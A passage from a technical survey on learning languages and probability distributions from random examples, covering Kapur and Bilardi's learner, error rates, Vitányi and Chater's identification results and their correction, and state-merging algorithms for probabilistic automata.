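Kapur and Bilardi (1992), in *Language Learning from Stochastic Input*, turned this into a general result. Their learner has a list of programs, one for each language, that always halt and decide whether a string belongs to that language. It also has a procedure that computes a lower bound on the probability of any string in any language. If the examples are drawn independently from a distribution that depends on the language, then the learner identifies any such family with probability one. The finite-state languages qualify, as does the family containing every finite set of numbers and one infinite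 set, although no learner can identify either family from arbitrary text.

If a language gives a string probability at least m, the chance that the string is missing from n draws is at most (1 − m)ⁿ. With m = 0.001, this bound falls to 1 per cent after 4,603 draws. A language that contains a string the source never produces therefore becomes less plausible as the sample grows.

A learner can use this by numbering all possible strings and giving each string in each language a deadline. The first string's deadline is the number of draws after which it has at most a 1 per cent chance of still being missing. The permitted chance is half a per cent for the second string, a quarter of a per cent for the third, and so on. After n draws, the learner checks the first n strings and rules out any language that lacks a string in the sample or contains a string that has missed its deadline. It then guesses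 the first remaining language on the list. If an overdue string later appears, it no longer counts against the language.

The learner eventually rules out for good every language listed before the true one. If a language lacks a string that belongs to the true language, the learner rules it out when that string appears. Otherwise the language is overgeneral and contains a string that will never appear, so the learner rules it out when the deadline for that string passes. The true language has at most a 2 per cent chance of ever missing a deadline, because the chances of missing successive deadlines are at most 1 per cent, half a per cent, a quarter of a per cent and so on, which add up to 2 per cent. With probability one it misses only finitely many deadlines, and all the late strings eventually arrive. Once they have arrived and the earlier languages have been ruled out, the learner guesses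 the true language forever.

Suppose the learner knows that each number k has probability at least 1 in 10ᵏ⁺¹ if the set is infinite. It lists the infinite set first, then the finite sets. If the true set is {0, 1, 2}, the number 3 is missing, but it would have probability at least 0.0001 under the infinite set. The deadline for 3, the fourth number in order, is about 66,800 draws, after which the learner guesses {0, 1, 2}. If the true set is {0, …, 9}, the learner must wait for the number 10, whose deadline is over a trillion draws. Identification with probability one therefore does not guarantee identification in a reasonable time.

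The learner does not need Horning's prior or likelihood, and it never learns the distribution. Its bounds may be far below the true probabilities. Halving every bound roughly doubles the deadlines, but the learner still converges. It also converges if the bounds are too high for only finitely many strings, because those strings eventually appear. With the thin-tailed source, infinitely many bounds would be too high, and the learner could reject the true language again and again.

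A stochastic grammar is a natural source of lower bounds on the probabilities of strings. Suppose the learner knows only that every option in a grammar's rules has probability at least 1/10. In ALL, the grammar for all strings of a's and b's, each letter takes one derivation step, so a string of k letters has probability at least 1 in 10ᵏ. The string a therefore has probability at least 1/10 under ALL, but it never appears if the true language is EVEN, which contains only strings with an even number of a's. The chance that ALL would fail to produce it in 44 draws is below 1 per cent. The bounds for all strings with an odd number of a's add up to 0.125, so a learner that looks for any of them needs only 35 draws to reach the same threshold. A learner that knew each of ALL's four options had probability exactly 1/4 would need only seven, a fifth as many, because half of ALL's probability would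 go to these strings.

Kapur and Bilardi describe their algorithm as rather simple and psychologically plausible. Its plausibility depends on the bounds, as the trillion draws above suggest, and is greater for common constructions than for rare ones. They also developed a more sophisticated learner from a probabilistic version of the telltale. For families learnable from all texts, this learner has Angluin's as a special case.

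### Probabilities that fall in a known order

Kapur and Bilardi report that variations of their scheme work under assumptions other than known lower bounds, for example when the strings' probabilities form a monotone sequence with respect to a given enumeration. The learner then knows an order in which no string in the language is more probable than one that comes before it. It has no numerical bound in advance, but it can use the strings it has seen to judge how probable an unseen string would be if that string were in the language.

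Suppose a candidate language contains two strings, and the one later in the order has appeared seven times while the earlier one has not appeared. If the candidate were the true language, each time one of the two appeared it would be at least as likely to be the earlier one. The chance of seeing the later string seven times before the earlier one is therefore at most 1 in 2⁷, which is below 1 per cent. A learner can require more appearances before rejecting a candidate when the strings are further down the order, so that with probability one it wrongly rejects the true language only finitely often.

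This works if the source keeps producing some string that comes after the missing one. An infinite language always has such a string, but a finite language may not, as with the sets {0, …, k} in their usual order. If the true set is {0, 1, 2}, the number 3 comes after everything in the sample, and monotonicity allows its probability under the infinite set to be arbitrarily small. The thin-tailed source is monotone, so monotonicity alone cannot make this family learnable.

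A limit on how steeply the probabilities fall would be enough. Suppose the learner knows that each number in the set is at least a tenth as probable as the one before it. Under the infinite set, 3 should then account for at least one in eleven draws of 2 or 3, and the chance of seeing 49 draws of 2 and none of 3 is below 1 per cent.

A learner may instead know a list of distributions that includes the true one, as Horning's learner did. *Identification of probabilities* (2016) explores how such computability assumptions make it easier to recover the probabilities themselves.

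### How fast the error falls

If a collection satisfies Angluin's condition, a learner can identify the target with probability one knowing only that the distribution is valid. Kalavasis and colleagues asked how quickly the probability of a wrong guess then falls. By their definition, a learner achieves a rate R(n) if, for every valid distribution, there are positive constants C and c such that the probability of error after n draws is at most C × R(cn). The learner must be the same for all distributions, but C and c may depend on the distribution.

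Their main theorem concerns countable collections in which at least two different languages share a string, since any other collection is trivially learnable. If the collection satisfies Angluin's condition, then for every function g(n) that grows more slowly than n, some learner achieves the rate e⁻ᵍ⁽ⁿ⁾, and no learner can do better than e⁻ⁿ. If the collection fails the condition, no learner achieves any rate that goes to zero.

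The limit of e⁻ⁿ arises because the two languages share a string. They can each have a distribution that gives this string a probability of at least 1/2. Whichever language is the true one, all n draws are then this string with probability at least 1/2ⁿ. The learner's guess from such a sample cannot be right for both languages, so for at least one of them the learner's error is at least 1/2ⁿ⁺¹ at infinitely many sample sizes.

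To approach this limit, Kalavasis and colleagues start with a learner that works on every text. For any valid distribution, there is some sample size t* after which, with probability at least 6/7, this learner makes no more mistakes. If t* were known, the new learner could divide its n draws into batches of t*, run the old learner on each batch, and take a vote. The chance that two sevenths or more of the batches give a wrong answer is at most e to the power −2n/(49t*). If t* were 100, for example, 113 batches, or 11,300 draws, would bring this chance below 1 per cent.

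But t* depends on the distribution, which the learner does not know. It therefore uses batches whose size grows slowly with n, and these eventually become long enough. The growing batches leave fewer votes, which is why the rate is slightly worse than exponential. With batches of about log n draws, for instance, the exponent is proportional to n/log n. Extra information or a simpler collection can remove this loss:

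| What the learner has | Collection | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positive examples | Any that satisfies Angluin's condition | e⁻ᵍ⁽ⁿ⁾ for any g(n) slower than n |
| Positive examples, and answers to whether one language contains another | Any that satisfies Angluin's condition | e⁻ⁿ |
| Positive examples | Finitely many languages | e⁻ⁿ |
| Positive examples | Finite languages only | e⁻ⁿ |
| Positive and negative examples | Any countable collection | e⁻ⁿ |

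In every row, the learner can also test whether a given string belongs to a given language. In the last row, the source gives every possible string a positive probability and labels each one correctly. The negative examples let the learner estimate a suitable batch size from the data instead of guessing it. Charikar and colleagues state the exponential rate for every collection that satisfies Angluin's condition, but their learner can be any function, computable or not.

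An exponential rate can still be very slow. Suppose the only candidates are {0} and {0, 1}, and the learner guesses {0} until it sees a 1. If the true set is {0, 1} and the number 1 has probability p, the chance of error after n draws is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls exponentially for every valid p, but if p is one in a million, the chance of error is still 37 per cent after a million draws. The learner can identify the set from any text without a lower bound on p, but no sample size keeps the error low for every valid distribution. If it knows that p is at least 0.001, 4,603 draws are enough to bring the chance of error down to 1 per cent.

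For collections that fail Angluin's condition, her 1988 result left two possibilities open. A learner might keep switching between entries that all describe the correct language, or it might make infinitely many mistakes while the probability of a mistake falls to zero as the sample grows. Kalavasis and colleagues rule out both, first showing that under some valid distribution the learner guesses a wrong language infinitely often with probability at least 1/3.

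They then suppose that under every valid distribution the error eventually stays below some constant less than 1/2. Splitting the sample into batches of log n draws and taking a majority vote would make the error shrink almost exponentially. The errors would then have a finite sum over all sample sizes, and by the Borel–Cantelli lemma the learner would make only finitely many mistakes with probability one. This contradicts the first result. So for every learner there is a valid distribution under which the error does not eventually stay below any constant less than 1/2.

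### More than one guess

Charikar and colleagues also relax the task by allowing the learner k guesses at each step and requiring only that, from some step on, at least one of them is always correct. Two guesses are enough for the collection containing the finite sets {0, …, n} and the infinite set. The learner always guesses the infinite set and uses its other guess for {0, …, n}, where n is the largest number seen so far. They prove that, in general, k guesses are enough exactly when the collection can be divided into k smaller collections that a learner can each identify with a single guess.

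Random examples from an unknown valid distribution do not enlarge this class either. If k guesses are enough for every text, they are also enough for random draws, at an exponential rate. If not, for every learner with k guesses there is a valid distribution under which it fails with probability at least 1/(k + 1). For a single guess this bound is 1/2, which is stronger than Angluin's 1/3 and agrees with the threshold that Kapur and Bilardi found. When the collection divides into k + 1 learnable parts, a randomized learner can match the bound by ignoring one part at random and using one guess for each of the others.

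Some collections cannot be learned with any fixed number of guesses at each step. Two guesses are enough for the collection made up of the set of all integers and the sets that lack one integer. If the collection also includes the sets that lack two, the learner needs three. Each additional missing integer allowed requires one more guess, so no fixed number is enough for the collection of all sets that lack only finitely many integers. But a program can list these sets and decide which integers belong to each. Given a lower bound on the probability of every integer in every set, Kapur and Bilardi's 1992 learner would identify the correct set with probability one, using a single guess at each step.

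## Identifying the exact probability distribution

Identifying the exact distribution that generated the examples is a more demanding goal than identifying the language. Horning's learner achieved this for a list of stochastic grammars. In *Identification of probabilities*, the computer scientist Paul Vitányi and the cognitive scientist Nick Chater asked whether a program could do the same for distributions in general. It can if another program can list the candidate distributions, but not if it knows only that the distribution is computable.

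### Approximating a bias and naming it

Vitányi and Chater start with a coin that lands heads with an unknown probability p, which the learner guesses after each flip. By the strong law of large numbers, the fraction of heads converges to p with probability one, so a learner that always guesses this fraction will eventually get arbitrarily close to p. The same method works for a language. The learner counts how often each string has appeared, and the relative frequencies converge to the true probabilities even if no program can calculate those probabilities.

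This learner's guess never stops changing and is rarely exactly p. If the coin is fair, the fraction of heads cannot be 1/2 after an odd number of flips, and after 10,000 flips the chance that it is exactly 1/2 is about 0.8 per cent.

To settle on a probability of 1/2, the learner must prefer it to the fraction it has observed, which might be 0.4987, and to every other number nearby. It can do this by choosing the first number on a list of candidates that fits the data well enough. But no list can contain every number between 0 and 1, because there are uncountably many of them and only countably many finite descriptions for a learner to guess. Vitányi and Chater therefore consider only computable distributions, for which a program can calculate the probability of any string to any desired accuracy. This still allows irrational probabilities such as 1/√2.

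### Candidates that a program can list

Their Theorem 1 adds a condition on the set of candidates. A set is computably enumerable if a program can list exactly its members, perhaps without ever finishing, and co-computably enumerable if a program can do the same for everything outside it. They prove that if the true distribution belongs to a set of computable distributions of either kind, and the source draws its examples independently, then an algorithm identifies the distribution in the limit with probability one.

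Coins with rational biases meet this condition, since a program can list 1/2, 1/3, 2/3, 1/4, 3/4 and so on. Stochastic grammars with rational rule probabilities, the class Horning used, also meet it. Angluin proved in 1988 that a learner can identify distributions from such a list, and the theorem extends this to sets whose complement a program can list.

In the proof, after n examples, the learner compares the probabilities each of the first n candidates assigns to strings with the observed frequencies. It guesses the first candidate for which every difference is smaller than √(ln n / n). If the language is infinite, the learner checks only the strings that have appeared and enough others to account for all but 1/√n of the candidate's probability.

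Any wrong candidate gives some string a probability that is wrong by a fixed amount. The tolerance √(ln n / n) shrinks to zero, so the learner eventually rejects that candidate permanently. Random fluctuations in the frequencies shrink slightly faster than the tolerance and, with probability one, exceed it only finitely often, so the learner eventually stops rejecting the true distribution. Only finitely many candidates come before the true one, so the learner eventually rejects them all and stops changing its guess.

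Suppose the coin's bias is 2/5. Of the six fractions before it in the list above, the nearest is 1/3, about 0.067 away. After 10,000 flips the tolerance is about 0.030, so the learner has almost certainly settled on 2/5. But if the bias is 501/1000, the earlier fraction 251/501 differs from it by only two millionths, and the learner needs more than seven trillion flips before the tolerance falls below that difference. Even a learner that knew the bias was one of these two fractions would need about 1.4 trillion flips to reduce its chance of error to 1 per cent.

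If a program can list only what lies outside the set, the learner starts with all programs and crosses out each one that appears on the list. It can never be sure that a remaining program belongs to the set. But it eventually crosses out every program outside the set that comes before the correct one, which is enough for identification in the limit.

### Examples that depend on one another

Vitányi and Chater extend the theorem to ergodic Markov chains. In a Markov chain, the probability of each item depends only on the item before it. An ergodic chain also has a single set of long-run frequencies, whatever its starting point. Suppose a chain over the letters a and b repeats the last letter with probability 4/5 and otherwise switches. In the long run half of the letters are a's, as with a fair coin, so the letter frequencies alone do not identify the chain. But the letters that follow an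 a are independent draws from one distribution, and the letters that follow a b are independent draws from another. The learner can therefore estimate the two distributions separately and test the listed chains against them.

If each item may depend on everything before it, the learner needs a different standard of success. Vitányi and Chater replace the distribution over single items with a measure μ, which gives a probability to every finite opening of an infinite sequence. They then use a definition of randomness due to the mathematician Per Martin-Löf. A sequence x₁, x₂, … is typical for a computable measure μ if it passes every computable test of randomness for μ. Equivalently, the quantity

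log₂(1/μ(x₁…xₙ)) − K(x₁…xₙ)

stays below some fixed bound for all n. The first term is the number of bits that μ would use to encode the first n items, and K is the length of the shortest program that prints them. The alternating sequence abab… has the right letter frequencies for a fair coin, but it is not typical. The coin's measure uses n bits for the first n letters, while a program needs only about log₂ n bits to print them, so the difference grows without limit.

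Vitányi and Chater's Theorem 2 assumes that the sequence is typical for at least one measure in a set, and that a program can list either the set or its complement. An algorithm can then identify a measure in the set for which the sequence is typical. The proof uses a list that repeats each measure infinitely often. The largest value of the quantity above is the measure's randomness deficiency, and the learner guesses the first measure whose estimated deficiency is less than its position in the list. If the sequence is typical for a measure with a deficiency of 50 bits, that measure may fail at position 3, but one of its later copies will pass. If the sequence is not typical for a measure, the deficiency is infinite, so every copy of that measure eventually fails.

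When the data are dependent, the learner may find a measure that fits them perfectly but is wrong about which strings are permitted. Suppose one source always draws from EVEN, the language of strings with an even number of a's. A second source tosses a fair coin once, then draws forever from EVEN if it lands heads, or from ALL, the language of all strings of a's and b's, if it lands tails. A typical sequence from the first source is also typical for the second, because the second gives each opening of the sequence at least half the probability that the first does. Only the second source can produce the string ab, but a learner that sees an endless sequence of strings from EVEN cannot tell which source produced it.

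The two measures may also give different predictions. For example, one source might produce a forever, while another produces 1,000 a's and then, with probability one half, switches permanently to b. An endless run of a's is typical for both, but after the first 1,000 a's, only the first source is certain to produce another a.

### Why computability is not enough

No program can list every computable bias and nothing else. Each computable bias has a program that calculates it, but some programs run forever without giving an answer, and no general method can remove them. If a program lists only genuine biases, we can construct one that it leaves out. We divide the interval from 0 to 1 into thirds and calculate the first bias accurately enough to find a third that does not contain it. We then divide that third into thirds, avoid the second bias in the same way, and continue. The intervals close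 in on a number that differs from every bias in the list, and this procedure is itself a program for calculating that number.

Vitányi and Chater (2012), in *Identification of Probabilities of Languages*, had nevertheless claimed that an algorithm with rounding errors could identify any computable distribution with a finite mean from independent examples. They used a list of functions that a program can produce and that includes every computable distribution. Each function's values sum to at most one, and a program can approximate them from below. The difficulty is finding the functions whose values sum to exactly one. If the values calculated so far add up to 0.999, the total may later reach one or stay below it, and no program can always determine which.

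Bienvenu, Figueira and colleagues (2014), in *Algorithmic identification of probabilities is hard*, proved that no algorithm can identify all computable distributions, or even all coins with computable biases. A simple argument shows why exact identification with probability one is impossible. Suppose a learning program identifies every coin with a rational bias. Given a fair coin, it has a 99 per cent chance of guessing a program that calculates 1/2 after some number of flips n. For any bias in a narrow interval very close to 1/2 but not including it, samples of n flips have almost the same probabilities as they do for the fair coin, so the learner still probably guesses 1/2, which is wrong.

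We then choose a rational bias inside the narrow interval and repeat the process with a larger sample. The intervals shrink to a single bias for which the learner is probably wrong at each of infinitely many sample sizes. This bias is computable because a program can find each new interval by running the learner on all possible samples and checking its guesses. The construction resembles the one for the thin-tailed source on which a learner of finite sets fails, except that here both possible outcomes of a flip are known from the start.

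Bienvenu and colleagues prove a much stronger result. For any learning program and any positive probability δ, there is a computable bias for which the program succeeds with probability less than δ. The program succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is a computable measure for which the sequence is typical and the randomness deficiencies stay below a common bound, even if the guesses keep changing. If the deficiencies may grow without limit from one guess to the next, a single algorithm succeeds on every sequence that is typical for some computable measure, which Bienvenu and colleagues had expected to be impossible.

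Vitányi and Chater accepted the correction and credit their correspondence with Laurent Bienvenu for showing that their error was trying to extract the genuine distributions from the larger list. The corrected version of *Algorithmic Identification of Probabilities* (2013) requires from the start a set of candidates that a program can list, or whose complement a program can list.

*Algorithmic learning of probability distributions from random data in the limit* (Barmpalias and Stephan, 2018) shows how much extra computing power would remove this requirement. It gives the learner an oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions no program can answer. The learner can then identify a suitable measure for every sequence that is typical for some computable measure exactly when the oracle is "high", meaning that it can be used to compute a function that eventually exceeds every computable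 function. With such an oracle, the learner can also guess whether a given program produces an output for every input, and its guesses may change but are eventually correct. It can then ignore the programs that fail and choose among the rest by adding each measure's deficiency to its position in the list.

Leonard Adleman and Manuel Blum had shown that these are also the oracles that make it possible to learn all computable sequences from their successive terms. Barmpalias and Stephan prove that a program without an oracle can still succeed in a weaker sense. It makes one correct guess infinitely often and every other guess only finitely often, but it may never stop making new wrong guesses between the correct ones.

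### The claim about language acquisition

In *The probabilistic analysis of language acquisition*, Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) had used the uncorrected theorem to argue that a child presumably faces "no insurmountable logical problems" in acquiring a language from positive data alone. They assumed only that the distribution of sentences is computable, and their algorithm was supposed to work for any such distribution without any language-specific knowledge. Vitányi and Chater later wrote that the theorem needs the same correction as their own.

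The conclusion still holds for any formalism if a program can list its grammars with their rational rule probabilities. Most grammars that linguists propose can be put in this form, and the list need not include any facts about English. But the learner needs such a list, so there is no universal algorithm of the kind Hsu and colleagues announced. The theorem does not cover even a one-rule grammar that turns S into a or b if its probabilities may be any computable numbers.

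This failure concerns the probabilities more than the permitted strings. A learner of the one-rule grammar can identify the language as soon as it has seen both a and b, even if it never learns their probabilities. Kapur and Bilardi's learner likewise identifies languages from lower bounds on the probabilities of strings. So the fact that no learner can identify every computable distribution does not by itself prevent a learner from ruling out overgeneral hypotheses, but the learner must have some other information about the source.

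Hsu and colleagues also estimated how long particular rules would take to learn, using a method from Hsu and Chater (2010) that does not depend on the flawed theorem. Like Horning's method, it selects the grammar that minimizes the total number of bits needed to encode the grammar and the data. For example, English speakers say "I'm gonna leave" but not "I'm gonna the store". A grammar without this restriction is shorter, but encoding the data then takes extra bits to record that "going to" was not contracted each time it comes before a place.

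Suppose stating the restriction takes 100 bits. If the shorter grammar gives contraction a 50 per cent chance, the restriction saves one bit on each uncontracted example and offsets its own length after 100 examples. If the chance is 90 per cent, the restriction saves 3.3 bits per example, and 31 examples are enough. The absence of a form is therefore more informative when the form is common in similar sentences. For example, people usually say "give the library books" rather than "give books to the library", which makes the absence of "donate the library books" easier to notice.

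Hsu and Chater converted examples into years using a corpus of 385 million words, 90 per cent of them written, and assuming that a child hears about six million words a year. Some restrictions appeared learnable within a few years, while others would take longer than a human lifetime. The restriction on contracting "want to", which excludes "Which team do you wanna win?", would take 3,800 years. These figures assume that the child's grammar uses 100,000 symbols. With 200 symbols, the times would be about half as long, but "want to" would still take 1,900 years. Hsu and colleagues therefore use the estimates to compare how easily rules can be learned, not to predict how long learning takes.

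Hsu and colleagues tested this ranking on adults, reasoning that people should be more confident about rules that are easier to learn. Two hundred native English speakers rated sentences online from 1 (completely fine) to 5 (extremely odd). The experiment covered 15 constructions, with two sets of four sentences for each. Every set contained an ungrammatical sentence, its grammatical counterpart, and a similar pair in which both forms were grammatical. Each participant saw only one sentence from any set. The researchers took the difference in ratings between the first two sentences and subtracted the difference between the other two, to remove the effect of any general dislike of contractions or other forms.

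| Predictor of the ratings | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Estimated learnability | r = 0.67, p = 0.006 | r = 0.63, p = 0.012 |
| Frequency of the construction | r = 0.43, p = 0.11 | r = 0.38, p = 0.16 |

In both sets, learnability predicted the ratings better than frequency did. But there were only 15 constructions, and the same people rated both sets, so the second result is not a fully independent confirmation. Hsu and colleagues also report no test of whether the two correlations differ. The estimate for "want to" implies that learners would need thousands of years to rule out a sentence that native speakers typically reject, as Vitányi and Chater themselves observe. Either the estimate is far too high, or speakers have some other source of information about the rule.

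Learnability in principle does not show that a child has enough data or time to learn. Hsu and colleagues do not establish how many sentences their algorithm would need. Vitányi and Chater describe their results as the "outer limits" of what is learnable, since the results ignore limits on both data and computation. Impossibility results for ideal learners apply directly to children, because such limits can only make learning harder, but positive results do not, because an ideal learner may need an impractical amount of data, such as the seven trillion flips for a coin with bias 501/1000.

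### Grammars with the same distribution

A learner that has identified the true distribution still cannot tell which of several stochastically equivalent grammars produced it, and these grammars may give the same string different structures. Suppose one grammar turns S into a or aS, while another turns S into a or Sa, and every option has probability 1/2. Both give a string of k a's the probability 1/2ᵏ, but they group its parts differently, so aaa is a(aa) in the first grammar and (aa)a in the second. Such groupings can affect meaning in a natural language. For example, "old men and women" describes the women as old only if "men and women" is grouped together.

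Vitányi and Chater point out that psychologists and linguists may want to know which of infinitely many equivalent grammars the brain uses. Researchers cannot determine this from strings alone, just as they cannot determine an expert's reward function from behaviour that several reward functions would produce.

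## Learning probabilistic automata and grammars from finite samples

Horning's enumeration eventually finds the right grammar, but it was too slow for some grammars with only three nonterminals. A much faster method for finite-state languages starts with a machine that reproduces the sample and simplifies it wherever that is consistent with the data. If the learner knows enough about the source, the data and computing time this method needs grow only polynomially, meaning no faster than a fixed power of quantities such as the number of states.

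### Probabilistic automata

A probabilistic deterministic finite automaton, or PDFA, has finitely many states, one of which is the start state. In each state it either stops or produces a letter and moves to the next state, with fixed probabilities that add up to one. The current state and the letter determine the next state, so each string follows a single path, and its probability is the product of the probabilities along that path.

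A probabilistic automaton with two states can generate EVEN, the language of strings with an even number of a's, if the language includes the empty string. The automaton starts in the state Even, where it stops, produces a or produces b, each with probability 1/3. Producing b keeps it in Even, and producing a moves it to the state Odd. In Odd, it produces a or b with probability 1/2 each, and a moves it back to Even while b keeps it in Odd. The string aba has probability 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/3, or 1/36. The string ab has probability zero because the automaton cannot stop in Odd.

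Each state has a distribution over the ways a string can continue from it, which Clark and Thollard call its suffix distribution. The string ends immediately with probability 1/3 from Even, but never from Odd. If two states have the same suffix distribution, merging them changes neither the permitted strings nor their probabilities.

### State merging

State merging uses this fact in reverse. It begins with many states and merges those whose observed continuations look alike. Baumgartner and Verwer (2026), in *PAC learning PDFA from data streams*, describe a common version:

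1. Build a prefix tree, which has one state for each opening of a string in the sample. Record how many strings pass through each state and how many end there. This tree generates only the strings in the sample.
2. Accept the root as the first state of the automaton. The states one letter beyond an accepted state are the candidates.
3. Compare the candidates with the accepted states. If two states are statistically alike, merge them, and then merge their successors where necessary so that each letter still leads to only one state.
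4. If a candidate matches no accepted state, accept it as a new one. Continue until no candidates remain.

A standard comparison comes from Alergia, an algorithm that Rafael Carrasco and José Oncina published in 1994. Suppose that f₁ of the n₁ strings reaching one state continue in a particular way, for example by ending at once, and that f₂ of the n₂ strings reaching another state do the same. The two states pass if, for every such continuation,

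|f₁/n₁ − f₂/n₂| < √(½ ln(2/α)) × (1/√n₁ + 1/√n₂).

The learner chooses α, and the chance that a comparison separates two states that are really the same is below 2α.

Suppose that 900 draws from the EVEN automaton give these counts:

| State in the prefix tree | Strings that reach it | Strings that end there | Proportion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 900 | 310 | 0.344 |
| After b | 288 | 101 | 0.351 |
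| After a | 302 | 0 | 0 |

With α = 0.05, the square root is 1.358. The tree's root and the state after b differ by 0.006, which is within the test's limit of 0.125. If their other continuations also agree, the learner merges them, which creates a loop on b. The tree's root and the state after a differ by 0.344, which exceeds the limit of 0.123, so the learner keeps the state after a as a new state, corresponding to Odd. Later, the state after aa matches Even and the state after ab matches Odd. The finite tree has then become the two-state automaton, which generates infinitely many strings.

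Of the 302 strings that began with a, none ended there, which is evidence for keeping Odd separate. Merging the two states would have produced a one-state automaton for ALL, the language of all strings of a's and b's. A wrong merge can therefore make the hypothesis too general, while a missed merge only leaves unnecessary states in the automaton.

Small samples make wrong merges likely. Among Feldman's ten strings, four begin with a, so the test allows a difference of 1.11 between the root and the state after a. Two proportions can differ by at most one, so this merge would pass. The later ones would pass too, and the learner would end with ALL. The test typically needs about 125 strings from the two-state automaton to separate Even from Odd. Horning's learner needed about seven to favor EVEN, but it was given two grammars to choose between and their rule probabilities.

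Finding the smallest automaton consistent with labelled examples is NP-hard. *Learning Deterministic Finite-State Machines from the Prefixes of a Single String* (2026) proves that the problem remains hard even when all the examples are prefixes of one string. State merging avoids this search by making a series of local choices. These choices can be wrong, but a large random sample makes errors unlikely if the states differ enough.

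### Clark and Thollard's guarantee

A finite sample seldom guarantees an exact answer. In 1984, Leslie Valiant proposed a weaker standard, probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which requires the learner's error to be below ε with probability at least 1 − δ. In its usual form, the learner must also succeed under every distribution. If standard cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient learner can do this for the finite-state languages, even with labelled examples.

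In *Partially Distribution-Free Learning of Regular Languages from Positive Samples*, Clark and Thollard argue that requiring a learner to succeed under every distribution makes little sense for natural language, because the people who produce the sentences have already learned the language. They propose allowing only distributions that a stochastic version of the target's kind of grammar or automaton can generate. For a regular language, the samples must come from a probabilistic deterministic finite automaton (PDFA) that gives positive probability to exactly the strings in that language.

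The usual measure of error would not penalise overgeneral hypotheses. The source never produces a string outside the target, so a learner that always guessed the language of all strings would have an error of zero. Clark and Thollard therefore require the learned language to be a subset of the target, and they define the error as the total probability of the target strings it leaves out.

Their learner succeeds in this sense with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of examples it needs is polynomial in n, |Σ|, 1/μ, 1/ε and 1/δ, where:

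- n is the number of states in the PDFA that produces the sample.
- |Σ| is the number of letters in the alphabet.
- μ is the minimum difference between states, or distinguishability. For any two states, there is some string whose probability as a continuation differs by at least μ between them.
- ε is the permitted error.
- δ is the permitted chance of failure.

In the EVEN automaton, the largest difference between the two suffix distributions is the 1/3 chance of ending immediately, so μ can be at most 1/3.

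The learner works in rounds and draws N new strings in each. It follows every string through the automaton built so far, and if the string leaves the automaton, the learner stores the remainder with the candidate state it has reached. Once a candidate has at least m₀ remainders, the learner compares it with the accepted states. It stops when no candidate has that many. The two quantities are

m₀ = (8/μ²) ln(48n|Σ|(n|Σ| + 2)/(μδ)) and N = 2n|Σ|m₀/ε.

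There are at most n|Σ| + 2 rounds. Apart from logarithmic factors, the total number of examples therefore grows in proportion to n²|Σ|²/(μ²ε).

The proof requires m₀ to be large enough that, with high probability, every observed frequency is within μ/4 of the true probability. Two samples from the same state then differ by less than μ/2 on every string. Samples from different states differ by more than μ/2 on at least one string, because the true distributions are at least μ apart. A threshold of μ/2 therefore separates the two cases, so every state and arrow in the learned automaton corresponds to one in the target. The learner omits only paths too rare to collect m₀ remainders, whose total probability is below ε.

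For the EVEN automaton, suppose the learner knows that μ is at least 0.3 and wants an error below 5 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. The formulas give a total of just over a million strings, while the Alergia test typically begins to distinguish the states at about 125. Clark and Thollard say they chose their algorithm for the simplicity of its proof rather than for efficiency.

They regard n as the main weakness of the bound because it is the number of states in the source, not in the smallest automaton for the language. The source may need exponentially more states than that automaton if its probabilities depend on details that do not affect which strings are permitted. The learner must also know μ, or a lower bound on it, and μ may be exponentially small.

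More recent algorithms still need this information. For its guarantee, Baumgartner and Verwer's learner requires an upper bound on the number of states and a lower bound on μ. It processes strings as they arrive, stores compressed counts and undoes merges that later data contradict. On one benchmark problem this reduced memory use from 3.1 gigabytes to 123 megabytes, although overall the models were slightly less accurate than those Alergia learned from all the data at once. The learner's running time can grow exponentially with the number of letters it looks ahead, though Baumgartner and Verwer outline a variant intended to avoid this.

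### Learning the probabilities as well

Clark and Thollard (2004), in *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata*, measure the error of a learned distribution by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average number of extra bits needed to encode strings from the source with a code designed for the learned distribution. The divergence is infinite if the learned distribution gives probability zero to a string that the source can produce. Their learner therefore gives every string a small positive probability, so the support of its answer is always ALL, the set of all strings. The answer may predict frequencies well, but its support does not show which strings the source can produce.

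This learner also needs an upper bound L on the average length of the strings generated from any state. To show why, Clark and Thollard describe a source that produces the string a with probability p very close to one, and otherwise produces b followed by repetitions of a fixed block such as aabb. The average number of repetitions is p/(1 − p). A sample of realistic size will probably contain only the string a, so the learner gets no information about the block and may waste about one bit on each repetition. Strings that begin with b have a total probability of only 1 − p, but each may waste about p/(1 − p) bits on average, so the average waste over all strings stays near one bit however rare these strings are.

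For the two-state EVEN automaton with L = 7 and the same values of μ, ε and δ, Clark and Thollard's formulas give a bound of more than 10²⁵ strings. The bound is polynomial, but it is too large to guide how much data to collect in practice. *PAC-learnability of Probabilistic Deterministic Finite State Automata in Terms of Variation Distance* (Palmer and Goldberg, 2007) obtains stronger results with a simpler algorithm by measuring error as variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability over all strings. Under this measure, a set of strings with a small total probability can contribute only a small error.

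### Why the states must differ

*On the Learnability of Discrete Distributions* (Kearns, Mansour and colleagues, 1994) shows that, if a widely held assumption about computation is true, no algorithm can efficiently learn a PDFA's probabilities without a limit on how similar two states may be.

Suppose a source produces strings of 100 binary digits. It chooses the first 99 by tossing a fair coin. Some of these positions are relevant, but the learner does not know which. The last digit is 1 if the relevant positions contain an odd number of 1s, and 0 otherwise, except that with probability 10 per cent the source reverses it. A PDFA with about 200 states can produce these strings. It has two parallel tracks, one for an odd count so far and one for an even count, and switches between them whenever a relevant position contains a 1.

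The noisy parity assumption states that, for some rate of reversals below one half, no efficient algorithm can learn the rule for the last digit from such examples. Kearns and colleagues prove that if this assumption is true, no efficient algorithm can learn a PDFA in a form that calculates the probability of any given string. Accurate probabilities would show which last digit is more likely after any 99 digits, and so reveal the rule. Kearns and colleagues leave open whether an efficient algorithm could learn a program that only generates strings with roughly the right probabilities.

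The obstacle is computation. Five hundred strings would almost certainly be enough to identify the relevant positions, because the correct set predicts the last digit about 90 per cent of the time and any other set about half the time, but there are 2⁹⁹ sets to consider. If the source never reversed the last digit, the learner could find the relevant positions quickly by solving linear equations. *Noise-Tolerant Learning, the Parity Problem* likewise notes that parity functions are efficiently learnable from noiseless data.

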